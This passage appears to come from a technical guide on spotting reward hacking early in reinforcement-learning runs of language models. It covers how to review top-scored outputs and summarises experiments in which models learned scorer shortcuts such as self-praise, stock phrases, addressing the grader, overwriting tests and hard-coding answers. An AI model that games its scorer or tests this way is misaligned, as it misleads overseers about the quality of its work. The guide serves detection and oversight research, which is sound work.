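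A fixed score threshold also admits a larger share of outputs as the policy improves. Suppose that, in the earlier example with a 2-point shortcut, training raises the quality of every output by 2 points and makes the shortcut five times as common. The threshold of 2.5 now admits about a third of all outputs instead of the top 0.9%, and the shortcut's share of that group drops from 33% to 14%. A reviewer would think the shortcut was disappearing. If the reviewer instead kept reading the top 0.9%, the shortcut's share would rise to 86%.

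Wang, Hao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.99 to measure how common a shortcut was among high-scoring outputs, and left the value undefined when fewer than 20 outputs qualified. This suited dating the shortcut's onset in runs where they already knew what the shortcut was. The threshold is less suited to early warning, because few outputs may qualify early in a run and the group becomes less selective as scores rise.

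Another solution is to subtract each prompt's average score before ranking all the answers together. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that when the goal was to select good training data, this made the selected answers 0.07 to 0.33 points worse on a 4-point scale, because some prompts really did have better answers than others. A reviewer looking for exploitation can accept that loss in quality, but it is simpler to choose the one or two highest-scoring answers for each prompt. If the scorer adds a constant to all of a prompt's scores, the order of its answers stays the same.

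This should be the main rule, supplemented by a short list of the highest scores overall in case a few outputs have broken the scorer completely. If several answers tie for the top score, the engineer should pick one at random and record the number of ties, since ties make the selection less informative.

### What to compare the top outputs with

Comparing the top output with a random output from the same checkpoint and prompt shows what the scorer selects for. Comparing it with the top output of an earlier checkpoint on the same prompt shows what has changed over time. A reviewer needs both, as these invented percentages illustrate:

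| Behaviour | Start, random | Start, top | Now, random | Now, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises its own answer | 1% | 5% | 4% | 30% |
| Gives a worked example | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Uses bullet points | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |

Self-praise is much more common among top outputs than random ones, and it is growing in both groups, so it is the pattern to investigate first. Worked examples are also associated with high scores, but training has not made them more common, and they may just be a sign of good answers.

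Bullet points have tripled, but they are no more common in the highest-reward outputs than in the others. This could be a harmless change of style, or a shortcut that has spread so widely that nearly every answer uses it when it helps, leaving little difference between the groups. Checkpoints from the middle of the run can help distinguish these explanations. If bullet points were once much more common among the top outputs, the scorer probably contributed to their spread.

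The earlier outputs should come from both the previous review and the starting policy, which provides a fixed baseline. In the format experiment by Wang, Hao and colleagues, the shortcut's share of high-scoring outputs took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. With a review every 50 steps, the rise from one review to the next would be only three or four percentage points.

Neither comparison proves exploitation, so a suspicious behaviour still needs regrading or another independent check.

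### An illustrative protocol for one checkpoint

The numbers below are an example for a run that trains a chat model on six types of task, not an established standard.

Before training, the engineer writes ten held-out prompts for each type, giving a fixed set of 60, and stores the sampling settings and the scorer. The starting policy answers every prompt 32 times, and reviewers read its best answers. At each later review, the steps are as follows:

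1. Choose 12 recent training prompts as the rotating supplement.
2. Sample 32 outputs for each of the 72 prompts from the current checkpoint, and for each of the 12 new prompts from the starting policy. This makes 2,688 outputs.
3. Rescore 100 stored outputs to check the scorer. If it has changed, rescore the old outputs before going on.
4. Score the new outputs. For each prompt, select the highest-scoring output from the current checkpoint and one at random from the other 31. Add the ten highest-scoring outputs overall that are not already on the list.
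5. For the fixed prompts, retrieve the top outputs from the starting policy and the previous review. For the supplement, select the starting policy's top outputs.
6. Shuffle the outputs for each prompt, hide their scores and checkpoints, and have a reviewer record any suspicious behaviour.
7. Calculate how common each behaviour is in every comparison group, separately for each task type and for the supplement.

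| Material | Outputs | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, current top and random | 120 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Fixed prompts, earlier top outputs (reread) | 120 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Supplement, current top and random, starting top | 36 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Highest overall | 10 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 286 | | 10.3 |

One reviewer would therefore need a little over ten hours, and a second independent reading would double that. Three minutes is enough to read about 1,000 tokens, or 750 words, at 250 words a minute, but checking facts or running code would take longer.

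The estimate is far too low for agents. Late in the search training that Chang and colleagues describe, a typical successful attempt contained about 33,000 tokens, which would take over an hour and a half to read. Reading the 166 new outputs in full would take more than 270 hours, so reviewers would have to read far fewer attempts, read only selected parts, or leave much of the reading to software.

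## Which signs of exploitation appear before measured quality falls?

A reviewer with two sets of top outputs still needs to know what to look for. The most detailed evidence comes from the planted-bonus experiment by Wang, Hao and colleagues, who knew which shortcut each model could learn and tracked how often it appeared throughout training.

### The CHERRL experiment

The researchers call their set-up CHERRL, short for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL. They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets: VerInstruct, which consists of instructions with checkable requirements, and HealthBench, which consists of open-ended medical questions. One judge, the model Qwen3.5-27B, graded each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric. A second judge, using the same model, looked for a single feature and returned 1 if it was there and 0 if it wasn't. The policy trained on the combination:

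proxy reward = clean grade + 0.5 × feature found

The four features were particular words or phrases (lexical bias), a polite or reassuring closing (tone), praise of the answer itself, and a rigid three-part structure (format). Each feature had one run on each of the two datasets, and six of the eight runs produced reward hacking. In the other two, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, the proxy reward and the clean grade stayed close together.

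The clean grade is the gold metric here. To check it, two of the researchers hand-graded answers from 24 points in training. Their grades differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

The researchers used two measures to determine when each shortcut appeared. One, the *reward gap*, is the average proxy reward minus the average clean grade over all outputs sampled at a step. The proxy reward differs from the clean grade only by the bonus, so the gap is half the share of outputs in which the second judge found the feature. For example, a gap of 0.10 means the judge found the feature in 20% of outputs.

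The second measure is shortcut prevalence among outputs with a proxy reward of at least 0.99. Each run had its own text-matching rules for detecting the shortcut. An output without the shortcut needs an almost perfect clean grade to qualify, while one with it needs a clean grade of only 0.49.

Onset is the first step at which both the gap and the prevalence, averaged over five neighbouring steps, reach their thresholds. Any particular threshold would be arbitrary, so the researchers tried all twelve combinations of three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four prevalence thresholds (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They reported the most common onset step and the full range.

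| Dataset and shortcut | Onset | Range | Odds ratio | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

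The benchmark is HealthBench itself for the first three rows and IFBench for the others. Training without a bonus gave scores of 47.4 on HealthBench and 33.3 on IFBench, so all six models trained with a bonus did worse. Self-praise took hold last on both datasets and lowered scores the most, by 11.3 points on HealthBench and 9.6 on IFBench. The absence of visible exploitation in the first 400 steps is therefore weak evidence that a run will stay free of it.

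Some of these losses would be easy to miss. The HealthBench models that learned stock phrases or polite closings still scored above the untrained model's 42.8, so an engineer with no clean run for comparison would have seen an improvement. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a judge model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising VerInstruct model even outscored the cleanly trained one, 10.5 to 8.5. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge favours some of the same patterns. If so, Arena-Hard would be a poor gold metric for this kind of failure.

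### Why some shortcuts arrive early

The odds ratios in the table partly explain the timing. The researchers calculated them from the first 60 steps, before any run had reached onset, and counted an answer as successful if its clean grade was above 0.5. Each ratio is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. For example, if 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be about 0.54, close to the measured values for that feature.

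Within each dataset, the lower the odds ratio, the later the onset. The researchers suggest that when a feature occurs together with good work, training reinforces both. When a feature tends to accompany poor work, its bonus has to make up for the lower grades. For example, if self-praising answers had clean grades 0.3 lower on average, the bonus of 0.5 would leave them only 0.2 ahead.

Six runs are too few to settle the matter. Self-praise may have been rarer at the start, and the researchers attribute the two runs without hacking to rarity. The size of the bonus also matters, since raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset of the HealthBench lexical shortcut from step 133 to step 70.

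If the explanation is right, the first shortcuts to spread are those that good answers also contain, so reviewers will have the most trouble telling them apart from real quality.

### Signs a reader can see

Stock words and phrases are the easiest sign to count. In the VerInstruct lexical run, the later answers were full of "empower" and related words. The model already used some of these words before the shortcut took hold, which helps explain why the onset in that run is uncertain. On HealthBench, the stock phrase was the "feel free" closing described earlier. An engineer who doesn't know which word to look for can count every short phrase in the starting and current top-scored sets and list those whose counts have grown most. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also mentions emojis and markdown formatting among the patterns that models often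 exploit.

Self-praise is harder to count because the wording varies. In CHERRL, it included postscripts about the response's quality, statements that the response had followed the instructions, and closing claims that it had met the user's needs. These sentences are about the answer rather than its subject, and they often come at the end, so a reviewer who reads only the openings will miss them.

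Some answers go further and address the grader. The physics answer described earlier did this without any planted bonus, stating that it met the rubric criteria. Users never see the rubric, so any mention of grading criteria in an answer meant for them deserves a closer look.

A template may be a repeated structure with no repeated words. In the VerInstruct format run, the policy organised more and more of its answers into three parts, using three headings, three bold labels or three parallel paragraphs. The researchers didn't count ordinary numbered lists of three, since many tasks call for them. This shortcut spread more slowly than the others, possibly because it was harder for the model to produce. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the three-part structure in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%.

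Coste and colleagues give an example of padding, which makes an answer longer without adding information. After 3,000 steps of training against a single reward model, their model correctly named the airport closest to Seattle, then repeatedly said that it was a major hub. Best-of-n sampling, which took the best of 12,500 answers from the model before reinforcement learning, produced one short sentence that ended with a garbled remark about a flight from San Francisco. A best-of-n preview may therefore miss padding that builds up gradually during training.

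Convergence is visible only when a reader compares answers to dissimilar prompts. In CHERRL, for example, answers about quite different medical problems came to end in the same way. Huang and colleagues describe a related effect among answers to the same prompt, which grew so alike late in training that the reward model often gave them nearly identical scores. A quick check is to cover the prompts and read only the first and last sentences of the top answers. If most would suit any prompt in the set, the policy has learned a template, or at least a tendency to repeat itself.

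Most of these examples involve planted bonuses, and the researchers wrote their matching rules knowing what each bonus rewarded. In an ordinary run nobody has that knowledge, and a new shortcut may not resemble any of these examples. In code, for instance, it might be a stored answer rather than a polite closing.

### What numbers can add

Software can track several quantities at every checkpoint with almost no extra compute. They help in deciding which outputs to read, but most of them also change in runs without reward hacking.

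**Length.** When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct against a fixed reward model with GRPO, its answers on AlpacaEval 2 became 36% longer. Its win rate against reference answers, as scored by a judge, rose from 15.8% to 25.6%, while its length-corrected win rate rose from 15.5% to 22.7%. Length accounted for some of the apparent gain, but most of it remained after the correction. Answers can also grow for reasons unrelated to the scorer. Verma (2026) points out in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that the way an algorithm averages its loss over tokens can favour longer or shorter answers, whether or not they are correct.

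Engineers often measure output diversity as *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. Falling entropy can accompany narrowing behaviour, but it can also mean the model has learned the task. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Yu Wang, 2026) compares 74 training runs, mostly of agents acting in simulated environments. Entropy fell to 0.095 in one run that was succeeding, and reached 0.04 in another just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. Verma likewise advises reading entropy alongside validation results.

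The spread of scores within each prompt is also worth recording because GRPO divides by it when computing advantages. Suppose four answers are equally good, but three score 0.800 and the fourth scores 0.801 because of a stock phrase. The mean is 0.80025 and the standard deviation is about 0.00043, which gives the fourth answer an advantage of 1.73. A bonus of 0.5 instead of 0.001 would give it the same advantage. Once honest answers all get the same score, GRPO can reinforce a bias too small to notice on the reward curve as strongly as a large one. Yu Wang found this effect in agents that received a small extra reward. Cutting that reward to a tenth of its size left the largest advantages at around 7, and training still collapsed.

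Exploitation usually requires the policy to move away from its starting point, which increases KL divergence, but learning requires this too. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed. Under best-of-n sampling, where KL divergence depends only on n, the gold score fell with some of these models but not with others. Performance on held-out data didn't predict which models would cause a fall either, since the model with the highest validation loss didn't cause one. Huang and colleagues found that continually updating the reward model moved the policy further from its starting point and produced better answers.

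**Disagreement between scorers.** This is the most direct of the numerical signs, because a shortcut that fools one scorer may not fool another. CHERRL's reward gap is itself a disagreement between two scorers, although it isolates the shortcut so neatly only because the researchers planted the bonus. Without a planted bonus, an engineer could use several reward models. Coste and colleagues scored each answer as

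average score − λ × variance of the scores

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Say five reward models all give one answer a score of 2, and give another answer 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Both average 2. The variances are 0 and 4, so with λ = 0.5 the first answer keeps its 2 points and the second drops to 0. A reviewer could use the same variance to choose outputs for reading, though Coste and colleagues used it to lower scores, both in training and in best-of-n sampling, and didn't test it as an alarm. It also can't reveal a mistake that all the scorers share, which is a real risk when they learn from the same data.

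None of these numbers will reveal a shortcut that never appears in the sample. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a way to estimate how often such rare exploits occur. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on exploits with the reasoning left out. They let the copy write its own reasoning, then begin the original model's output with that text, which makes an exploit more likely. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving less weight to text that the original model would rarely have written. Early in training, the estimates of absolute exploit rates were too low by orders of magnitude, so an estimate near zero does not prove that the model is safe. The method also needs examples of the exploit, which limits it to shortcuts that someone has already thought of.

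### Early signs of collapse

Two other published warning signs predict a different failure, in which the reward falls. This collapse is well known in agents that search for information over several turns. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reviews proposed explanations, including numerical instability, rollouts unlike those the model has seen before, and rewards that come too rarely.

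Verma trained a search agent and recorded how many turns it took per question. In a series of experiments that normalised each component of the reward separately, the turn count became erratic and spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell. As a rule of thumb, Verma recommends saving a checkpoint and intervening when the count passes 1.5 times its baseline. The evidence for this threshold is thin, since it comes from one agent and four related experiments, all of which failed, one after running out of memory.

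Yu Wang tested a warning rule more carefully, using agents that carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation with a limit of 50 steps per attempt. The agents earned 10 points for completing a task and at most 0.1 per attempt for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, these predictions accounted for much of the remaining difference in reward, and dividing by the standard deviation scaled that small difference up to the size of a large one. The agents learned to stay where nothing surprising could happen. In a replay, a collapsed agent visited an average of 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and 93% of its actions repeated the previous action.

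Wang's rule raises an alarm when three conditions have all occurred:

- entropy has declined
- prediction accuracy has reached at least 0.95
- attempts last at least 95% of the maximum length

Wang set these thresholds using four collapsed runs and then applied the rule to fourteen others. It flagged all three collapses among them, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, and raised at most one false alarm in the eleven healthy runs. These lead times are measured to the point where the success rate had fallen almost to zero for good. Success starts to decline earlier, and nothing Wang tried could rescue a policy once this began, so a warning 13 steps ahead may come too late. The rule also doesn't cover collapses in which attempts stay short, two of which occurred in other runs.

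Neither rule helps an engineer much in detecting exploitation while the reward is rising. Verma mentions another run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. An alarm designed to predict a drop in reward would not help there, because the reward did not drop. Wang's agents exploited the prediction reward, in that they maximised it at the expense of the task. But success was worth a hundred times as much, so the total reward fell, and an ordinary reward curve would have shown the problem. In the six CHERRL runs with hacking, by contrast, the total reward kept rising.

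### Telling exploitation from harmless drift

A reviewer who finds a spreading feature can test it most directly by removing it from the answer and scoring the answer again. If the score falls, the feature was raising the reward, and the reviewer then has to find out whether it also improved quality.

This invented example uses CHERRL's bonus of 0.5. At the latest review of a model trained on health questions, three features have become more common in the top-scored set: self-praising closings, short paragraphs, and advice on when to see a doctor. The reviewer takes 20 top answers that have all three and makes three copies of each, one without the self-praise, one with its paragraphs merged, and one without the advice. The scorer grades every version, and medically trained readers rate the quality of each from 0 to 1 without knowing the scores or which version is the original.

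| Version | Average proxy reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| Without self-praise | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| With paragraphs merged | 1.27 | 0.77 |
| Without advice on seeing a doctor | 1.10 | 0.60 |

Self-praise raised the score by half a point without improving quality, so it is a shortcut. Removing the advice lowered quality by about as much as the score, so the reward for it was justified. Short paragraphs had almost no effect on the score or quality and are probably harmless drift.

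The reviewer should still check the 0.01 difference for paragraphs, because grades are noisy and any edit might shift them slightly. This means rescoring the originals and making a comparable edit that shouldn't matter, such as deleting a neutral sentence. If these also move the average by 0.01, noise or the act of editing is enough to explain the difference. If they don't, the reviewer should compare the difference with the spread of scores within each prompt, since 0.01 is trivial when answers differ by 0.2 but substantial when they differ by 0.005.

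The table shows what self-praise adds to a finished answer, but not whether the rest of the answer has become worse. To check that, the reviewer removes any self-praise from current and earlier answers to the same prompts and compares their quality. Suppose the average was 0.70 at the start, 0.76 at the previous review and 0.77 now. The policy is exploiting the scorer, but the underlying work hasn't deteriorated, so this is when an early warning should appear. If quality had instead dropped from 0.76 to 0.65, the warning would be late, whether self-praise was already replacing real work or something else had gone wrong in training.

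The reviewer can also test a closing phrase by adding it to answers from the starting policy. If those answers gain half a point, that confirms the result of the first test. Some features are hard to remove cleanly. A three-part template usually requires rewriting, and the readers then have to confirm that the content is still the same. For code suspected of returning stored answers, new test inputs are better than any edit.

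Removing a feature may also improve the answer without changing the score. The feature is then a defect that the proxy reward doesn't penalise, but it isn't reward hacking, because the scorer isn't rewarding it. It may have spread because it happened to accompany good answers.

### How far ahead do the signs appear?

No published study appears to have measured how many steps pass between the first visible change in the top-scored set and the peak of the gold metric. CHERRL's onset comes later than that first change. It requires a reward gap of at least 0.08, by which point the second judge finds the feature in at least 16% of all outputs. In the earlier worked example of a shortcut that damages quality, average quality peaked when the shortcut reached about 21% of outputs, so an alarm at CHERRL's onset would have given little or no lead. *SimHack* dates onset even later, at the first step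 where half of all rollouts hack. It also found that changing the learning rate, the order of the training data or the number of rollouts could greatly alter how hacking developed from the same starting policy, so a lead time measured in one run may not hold in another.

The CHERRL results allow a narrower comparison between the top-scored outputs and the average over all outputs. In the VerInstruct format run, the shortcut's smoothed share of high-scoring outputs passed 20% at step 171 and 25% at step 224. No combination of thresholds put the onset before step 301, so the reward gap must have reached its threshold later than the share did. Someone watching the top outputs could have noticed the change about 130 steps before the gap reached even its lowest threshold. The HealthBench lexical run showed no such lead. The shortcut's share reached 20% at step 93, two steps after the reported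 onset, and rose to 60% within another 18 steps.

Even the 130-step lead may be an overestimate, because the matching rules probably caught some three-part answers that had nothing to do with the bonus. It is also a lead over the reward gap, and the clean grade could have peaked earlier or later. To measure the lead over that peak, researchers would need people who don't know the planted bonus to read the top outputs in order and record the step at which they first become suspicious. Subtracting that step from the step at which the clean grade peaked would give the lead time for each run.

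## How often should checkpoints be reviewed, and how many outputs should be read?

Reviewing checkpoints gives early warning only if reviewers look while a shortcut is still spreading and read enough outputs to find it. Simple probability gives the number of outputs to read. The interval between reviews is harder to choose because some shortcuts have spread more than fifty times as fast as others.

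### The chance of seeing a shortcut

Suppose that a share p of the top-scored set shows a shortcut. An output picked at random from that set lacks it with probability 1 − p, and n independent picks all lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the shortcut at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of top-scored set with the shortcut | 20 outputs read | 60 outputs | 120 outputs | 300 outputs |
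|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 70% | 95% |
| 2% | 33% | 70% | 91% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 88% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The 20 outputs that Roitman's guide recommends would thus miss a shortcut with 5% prevalence about a third of the time.

Reading random outputs would take far longer. In the earlier example with normally distributed quality, a shortcut that appears in 5% of outputs scoring above 2.5 appears in only about 0.1% of all outputs. A reviewer would need to read about 2,800 random outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it. At three minutes each, that is 140 hours, compared with three hours for a list of 60 outputs scoring above 2.5. Filling that list requires more sampling, though. Only about 0.65% of outputs score above 2.5, so the engineer has to sample and score about 9,200 to find 60.

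The illustrative protocol described earlier uses the best of 32 answers to each of 60 prompts, which takes only 1,920 samples but is less selective. The same shortcut would make up about 1.6% of the selected answers, so reading all 60 would give a 63% chance of seeing at least one example, compared with 6% for 60 random outputs. Reaching 95% with the best of 32 would take about 180 prompts.

These figures assume that the reviewer always recognises the shortcut on sight. At 5% prevalence, a reviewer who notices it only half the time has a 78% chance of finding it in 60 outputs, compared with 95% for one who always does. A single odd answer also may not look like a pattern. The chance that those 60 outputs include at least three examples is 58%, and raising it to 95% takes 124 outputs.

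The formula also assumes that the outputs are independent. If a shortcut appears in every top answer to 5% of prompts and in no answers to the rest, reading one answer to each of 60 prompts still gives a 95% chance of finding it, but reading five answers to each of 12 prompts gives only 46%. Adding prompts is therefore better than reading more answers to the same ones.

Runs that mix several types of task need more reading, since a shortcut may occur in only one type. If a shortcut appears in 5% of one type's top answers, reading the top answers to ten prompts of each type gives a 40% chance of seeing it. Raising that chance to 95% requires reading 59 outputs per type, or 354 for six types.

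### What an empty review rules out

After finding nothing, an engineer can ask how common the shortcut might still be. Setting the chance of missing it, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n. With no examples in 20 outputs, the limit is 14%. With none in 60 it is 4.9%, and with none in 300 it is 1%.

These limits apply to the top-scored set. In the normal-distribution example, 4.9% of that set corresponds to about 0.1% of all outputs, so finding no shortcuts in the set is stronger evidence about the whole policy than 4.9% suggests. But this holds only if the shortcut raises outputs' scores enough to put them in the set and the reviewer would recognise it.

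Training also samples far more outputs than reviewers read. The runs in *SimHack* typically sampled 256 rollouts per step, so a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 outputs would appear about 26 times in 100 steps. Reviewers could still miss it in a small sample, so finding nothing in one review doesn't justify skipping the next.

### Estimating hacking that is too rare to sample

If engineers could measure very low hacking rates, they could tell whether a run was likely to encounter a shortcut at all. EleutherAI tried to do this with the importance-sampling method described earlier, which starts the model's reasoning with text from a copy fine-tuned on exploits. Each resulting exploit counts in proportion to

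probability of that start under the original model / probability under the copy

If the copy starts an output a certain way 10% of the time and the original does so once in a million attempts, an exploit that follows that start gets a weight of 0.00001.

The researchers tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, using coding problems with deliberately flawed checkers. They produced the hacking by fine-tuning the model on examples rather than by reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning made the learning curve more predictable. They sampled 64 ordinary attempts per problem to measure the true hacking rate at early checkpoints.

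| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The first estimate is about 100,000 times too low. In a run with 100,000 rollouts, the expected number of exploits would be 0.0003 under that estimate, compared with 29 at the measured rate. The 140% estimate is impossible as a rate, but it can arise when a few samples with very large weights dominate the average.

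Early exploits were mostly accidental, which explains the low estimates. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning in 62.5% of the exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. The copy's reasoning was about exploiting the checker from the start, so the method sampled deliberate exploits and missed the accidental ones, which were more common. If a model hacks by accident once in 1,000 attempts and on purpose once in a million, sampling only the deliberate hacks gives an estimate near one in a million.

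The trend was more informative. The researchers fitted a slope to the estimates from the first few checkpoints, and the slope perfectly separated six cases in which exploitation later exceeded 10% from ten in which it didn't. However, eight of those ten came from models trained on unrelated data, so separating them was much easier than predicting the outcome of a single reinforcement learning run. A rising estimate may be a good reason to review sooner, but a low estimate doesn't justify waiting longer.

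### How fast shortcuts spread

Wang, Hao and colleagues report that the shortcut's incidence rose by "at least 40%" within 100 steps of onset in five of the six hacking runs in the planted-bonus experiment. They almost certainly mean percentage points, because in the sixth run, which used the three-part format, incidence rose slowly from 20% to 30%. That is a relative increase of 50%, so the run would hardly be an exception if they meant relative growth.

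The size of the bonus affected when the rise began more than how fast it went. With bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the HealthBench stock phrase took 29, 18 and 20 steps to rise from 20% to 60% of high-scoring outputs, and the format took about 140 steps to gain its ten points in every case. So an engineer can't assume that a weak bias in the scorer will spread slowly once it starts to spread.

Hacks grew faster in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a set of experiments by Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word. The word "midnight" started in 1.56% of stories and reached half of them in 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps, and "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when training ended at step 100.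 Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks spread slowly but are still a risk. The exact relationship between starting frequency and speed is less certain, because the starting percentages match counts out of 640, so the one for "Tuesday" would come from a single story.

To compare these runs, suppose that a shortcut's odds grow by the same factor at every step, as in the idealised training path described earlier. Raising its probability from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19. If the log odds rise by g per step, that increase takes log(19)/g steps.

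| Shortcut | Measured rise | Steps from 5% to 50% at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| "Midnight" | 1.56% to 50% in 18 steps | 13 |
| HealthBench stock phrase | 20% to 60% in 18 steps | 30 |
| "Tuesday" | 0.16% to 47.7% in 100 steps | 46 |
| Three-part format | 20% to 30% in 140 steps | 760 |

The stock phrase and format figures cover only high-scoring outputs, so they differ slightly in what they measure from the "midnight" figures. Even so, they show that reviews at a fixed interval can miss a shortcut as it spreads. If checkpoints are reviewed every 100 steps, the chance that a review occurs while the shortcut appears in 5% to 50% of the measured outputs is about 13% for "midnight" and 30% for the stock phrase. The format would stay in that range for seven or eight reviews.

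Coding runs vary just as widely in how quickly hacking appears. On problems where Qwen3-4B could overwrite the tests for its own code, it attempted this in 0.09% of outputs before training and was doing it regularly after 80 to 100 steps. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, however, Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit flawed checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and some of that gap came from genuine attempts that contained bugs.

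How fast a hack spreads also depends on how hard the honest task is. Prime Intellect rewarded the word "silver" in a set of writing exercises. The word reached half of outputs in 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every stated requirement to earn any of the ordinary reward, which it almost never did. It took 58 steps when partial credit let honest improvement raise the reward gradually, and 47 steps when the exercise was so easy that the ordinary reward was at its maximum from the start. These are small experiments with one small model, but they suggest reviewing checkpoints more often when honest work stops earning additional reward.

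### Forecasting onset with SimHack

*SimHack*, released in October 2026, draws on 325 training runs that used 33 recipes. A recipe consists of the starting model, the prompts and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems with one of two loopholes. One loophole let the model define the function that tested its code, and the other let it pass by hard-coding the answers to the examples given in the prompt. Onset is again the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack.

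The researchers then built a simulator to predict onset without training the target model. For each prompt, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other result. It draws simulated rollouts, calculates their advantages much as group relative policy optimisation does, and updates the probabilities for every prompt. Results on one prompt can change the probabilities on others, because a model that learns to hack one problem may start hacking similar ones.

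The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict onset for eight recipes with the larger one. Its median predictions were off by 11.3% on average. For comparison, they used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median onset of five others, which differed only by chance, and the average error was 23.5%. For a recipe that put the most hackable prompts last, the error was 44.5%.

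Both averages look slightly better than they should because they include one low-learning-rate recipe that had zero error under both methods. Its error was probably zero because its runs never reached onset and the researchers used the final step as the onset for all of them. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs.

Hacking began earlier with more rollouts per prompt, presumably because the policy had more chances to discover a rare hack. It also began earlier when training started with easy prompts than it did with many other orders. The researchers suggest that this order concentrates difficult prompts late in training, and that correct answers to those prompts are rare and so compete less with hacks. Four prompt orders chosen with the simulator to delay hacking pushed its onset back by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary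 orders.

A low hacking rate before training didn't guarantee a late onset, since some policies reached the threshold sooner than others that had initially hacked more. Prime Intellect found a closer link between initial frequency and speed of onset, but it compared words within a single task, using the same model and settings.

Because onset varies so much, it is safer to plan reviews around an early estimate, such as the step by which 20% of simulated runs have reached onset. Reviews need to start well before that step, because half of all rollouts are already hacking at onset. If the estimate is step 120 and pilot runs take 30 steps to go from 5% of rollouts hacking to half, frequent reviews should be under way before step 90. The engineer should recalculate both step numbers after any change to the number of rollouts or the order of prompts.

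The simulator was only slightly better than five real runs at estimating the 20% date, with a normalised loss of 7.9% against 8.3%. It also needs reference runs in which software can label the hacks, so it can't forecast a shortcut nobody has thought of. Its reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for an average run of the larger model, so it is most useful for comparing several recipes.

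### Spacing reviews by steps, KL divergence or reward

Reviews are simplest to schedule by training step, but a step can change the policy a lot or very little. Doubling the learning rate or the number of rollouts changes how much the policy shifts in 100 steps.

KL divergence measures the change in the policy directly. The drawback is that a shortcut can spread widely with very little of it. Raising a shortcut's prevalence from p to q requires a KL divergence of at least

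q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Reward hacking can rise from 1% to 5% of outputs with a KL divergence of as little as 0.04 nats, and from 1% to 36% with about one nat. Legitimate learning usually adds far more to the total divergence.

A sudden acceleration in KL divergence can still be a useful trigger for a review. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) abandons unpromising training settings early by stopping a trial if KL divergence rises by more than a set proportion at each of several consecutive steps. It also stops a trial if reward falls by more than a set proportion, or stays at zero, for several steps. An engineer could use the same conditions to call for a review instead. The KL condition needs a minimum absolute value, because a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 nats early in training is a doubling but may mean nothing. The reward condition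 would help detect collapse, but not exploitation while reward is rising.

Reward gain is a third way to space reviews. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used it to choose checkpoints for studying how hacking changed during training:

1. Select the earliest checkpoint with a recorded reward.
2. Move forward to the first checkpoint whose reward is at least δ higher than that of the last one selected.
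3. Repeat until the end of training.
4. Add the checkpoint with the highest reward if it isn't already included.

They used δ = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that successive checkpoints have rewards of 0.40, 0.43, 0.46, 0.47, 0.52, 0.51, 0.60 and 0.61. The procedure selects 0.40, 0.46, 0.52 and 0.60, and adds 0.61 as the highest. During a live run, the engineer can apply the first three steps as training proceeds, but has to wait until training ends to apply the last.

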